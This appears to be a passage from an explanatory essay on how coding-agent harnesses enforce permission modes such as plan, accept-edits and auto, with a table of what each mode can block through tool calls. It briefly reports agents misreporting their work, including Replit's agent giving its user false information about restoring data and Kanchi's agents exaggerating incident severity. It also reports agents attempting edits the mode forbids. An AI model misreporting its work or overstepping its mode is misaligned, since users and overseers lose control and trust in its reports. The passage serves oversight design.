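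When the mode changes, the harness has to apply the new mode to helpers already at work as well as those that start later. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can continue after its parent changes course. For example, a helper started during the first repair could still be editing when the user switches back to plan mode.

The harness also can't detect that the user has chosen the wrong mode. In Claude Code's terminal version, when auto mode is available, Shift+Tab moves from manual mode to accept-edits, then plan, then auto. The modes before and after plan mode both let the agent make ordinary edits in the project without asking, so one press too few or too many permits the edits the user meant to prevent. When Claude Code is asking the user to approve a plan, Shift+Tab approves it.

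A hard limit set by an administrator can reduce the damage, but it can't account for what the user intended. The agent may be better able to infer this. For example, if the user writes "just tell me what you would change" while the session is in accept-edits mode, an agent that knows the mode can notice the mismatch and refrain from editing.

### Modes that tool calls can express

These cases differ in how much of the mode a harness can state as a limit on calls.

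| Mode | Limit that the harness can enforce | What still depends on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | No tool or command may write | Little, if the system also covers remote services |
| Plan before editing | No writes except to the plan until approval | Whether the result is a usable plan |
| Ask before each edit | Every edit waits for an answer | Whether the agent describes the edit fairly |
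| Draft but do not send | No call may send or publish | Whether sharing a draft counts as sending it |
| Advise only | No tool may change anything | Whether advice becomes pressure or a command |
| Tutor without giving answers | The harness withholds the answer sheet | Whether a hint reveals the answer |

A harness can generally enforce a mode well when the forbidden result is visible in a tool call or when the operating system can prevent it. It has much less control when the mode concerns what the agent reveals, claims or encourages in its text. Plan mode is mostly enforceable, so a plan mode that relies only on text instructions is hard to justify when the product could also block edits.

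### Why the model should still know its mode

Even where the harness can block every forbidden edit, the model works better if it knows which mode it is in. A model that knows it is planning is less likely to keep trying to edit, which saves steps and perhaps interruptions. In auto mode, Claude Code normally goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, so an agent that repeatedly attempts forbidden actions can undo much of the convenience of automatic review.

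Clear refusals help too. ContextCov names the rule that a command broke and suggests what to do instead. Agents using it needed an average of 1.67 rounds of feedback, compared with 2.85 when a model criticised their work. In plan mode, a useful refusal would tell the agent that the mode is on and to put the edit in its plan.

Knowing the mode should also improve the agent's plan. An agent that sees only that the edit tool is missing may assume a fault and stop, whereas one that knows the user will review a proposal can explain the change, its risks and how to test it. OpenDev restricts its planner's tools and also gives it specific instructions to cover these points. The planner can't learn what the user needs from the tools alone, but Bui did not measure how much the instructions improve the plans.

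The harness has the least control over whether the agent reports truthfully. It can stop the agent from changing the function, but usually not from writing that the test is fixed. Replit's agent gave its user false information about restoring the data, and Kanchi's agents exaggerated the severity of their incidents even with enforcement in place. A harness can show the stored mode and list the files that changed, which lets the user check some claims, but it can't ensure that the agent's explanation is accurate.

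Gates and reviewing models can also fail, so a model that holds back on its own provides another layer of protection.

Blocked attempts can show whether the model itself holds back. The logs OpenAI collects from Codex include tool calls that reviewers approved or denied, along with the results. If two plan-mode sessions both left the files unchanged, but the harness blocked ten edits in one and none in the other, that would reveal a difference in obedience. Much of this evidence disappears if the harness leaves out the edit tool, because the model then has fewer ways to attempt an edit.
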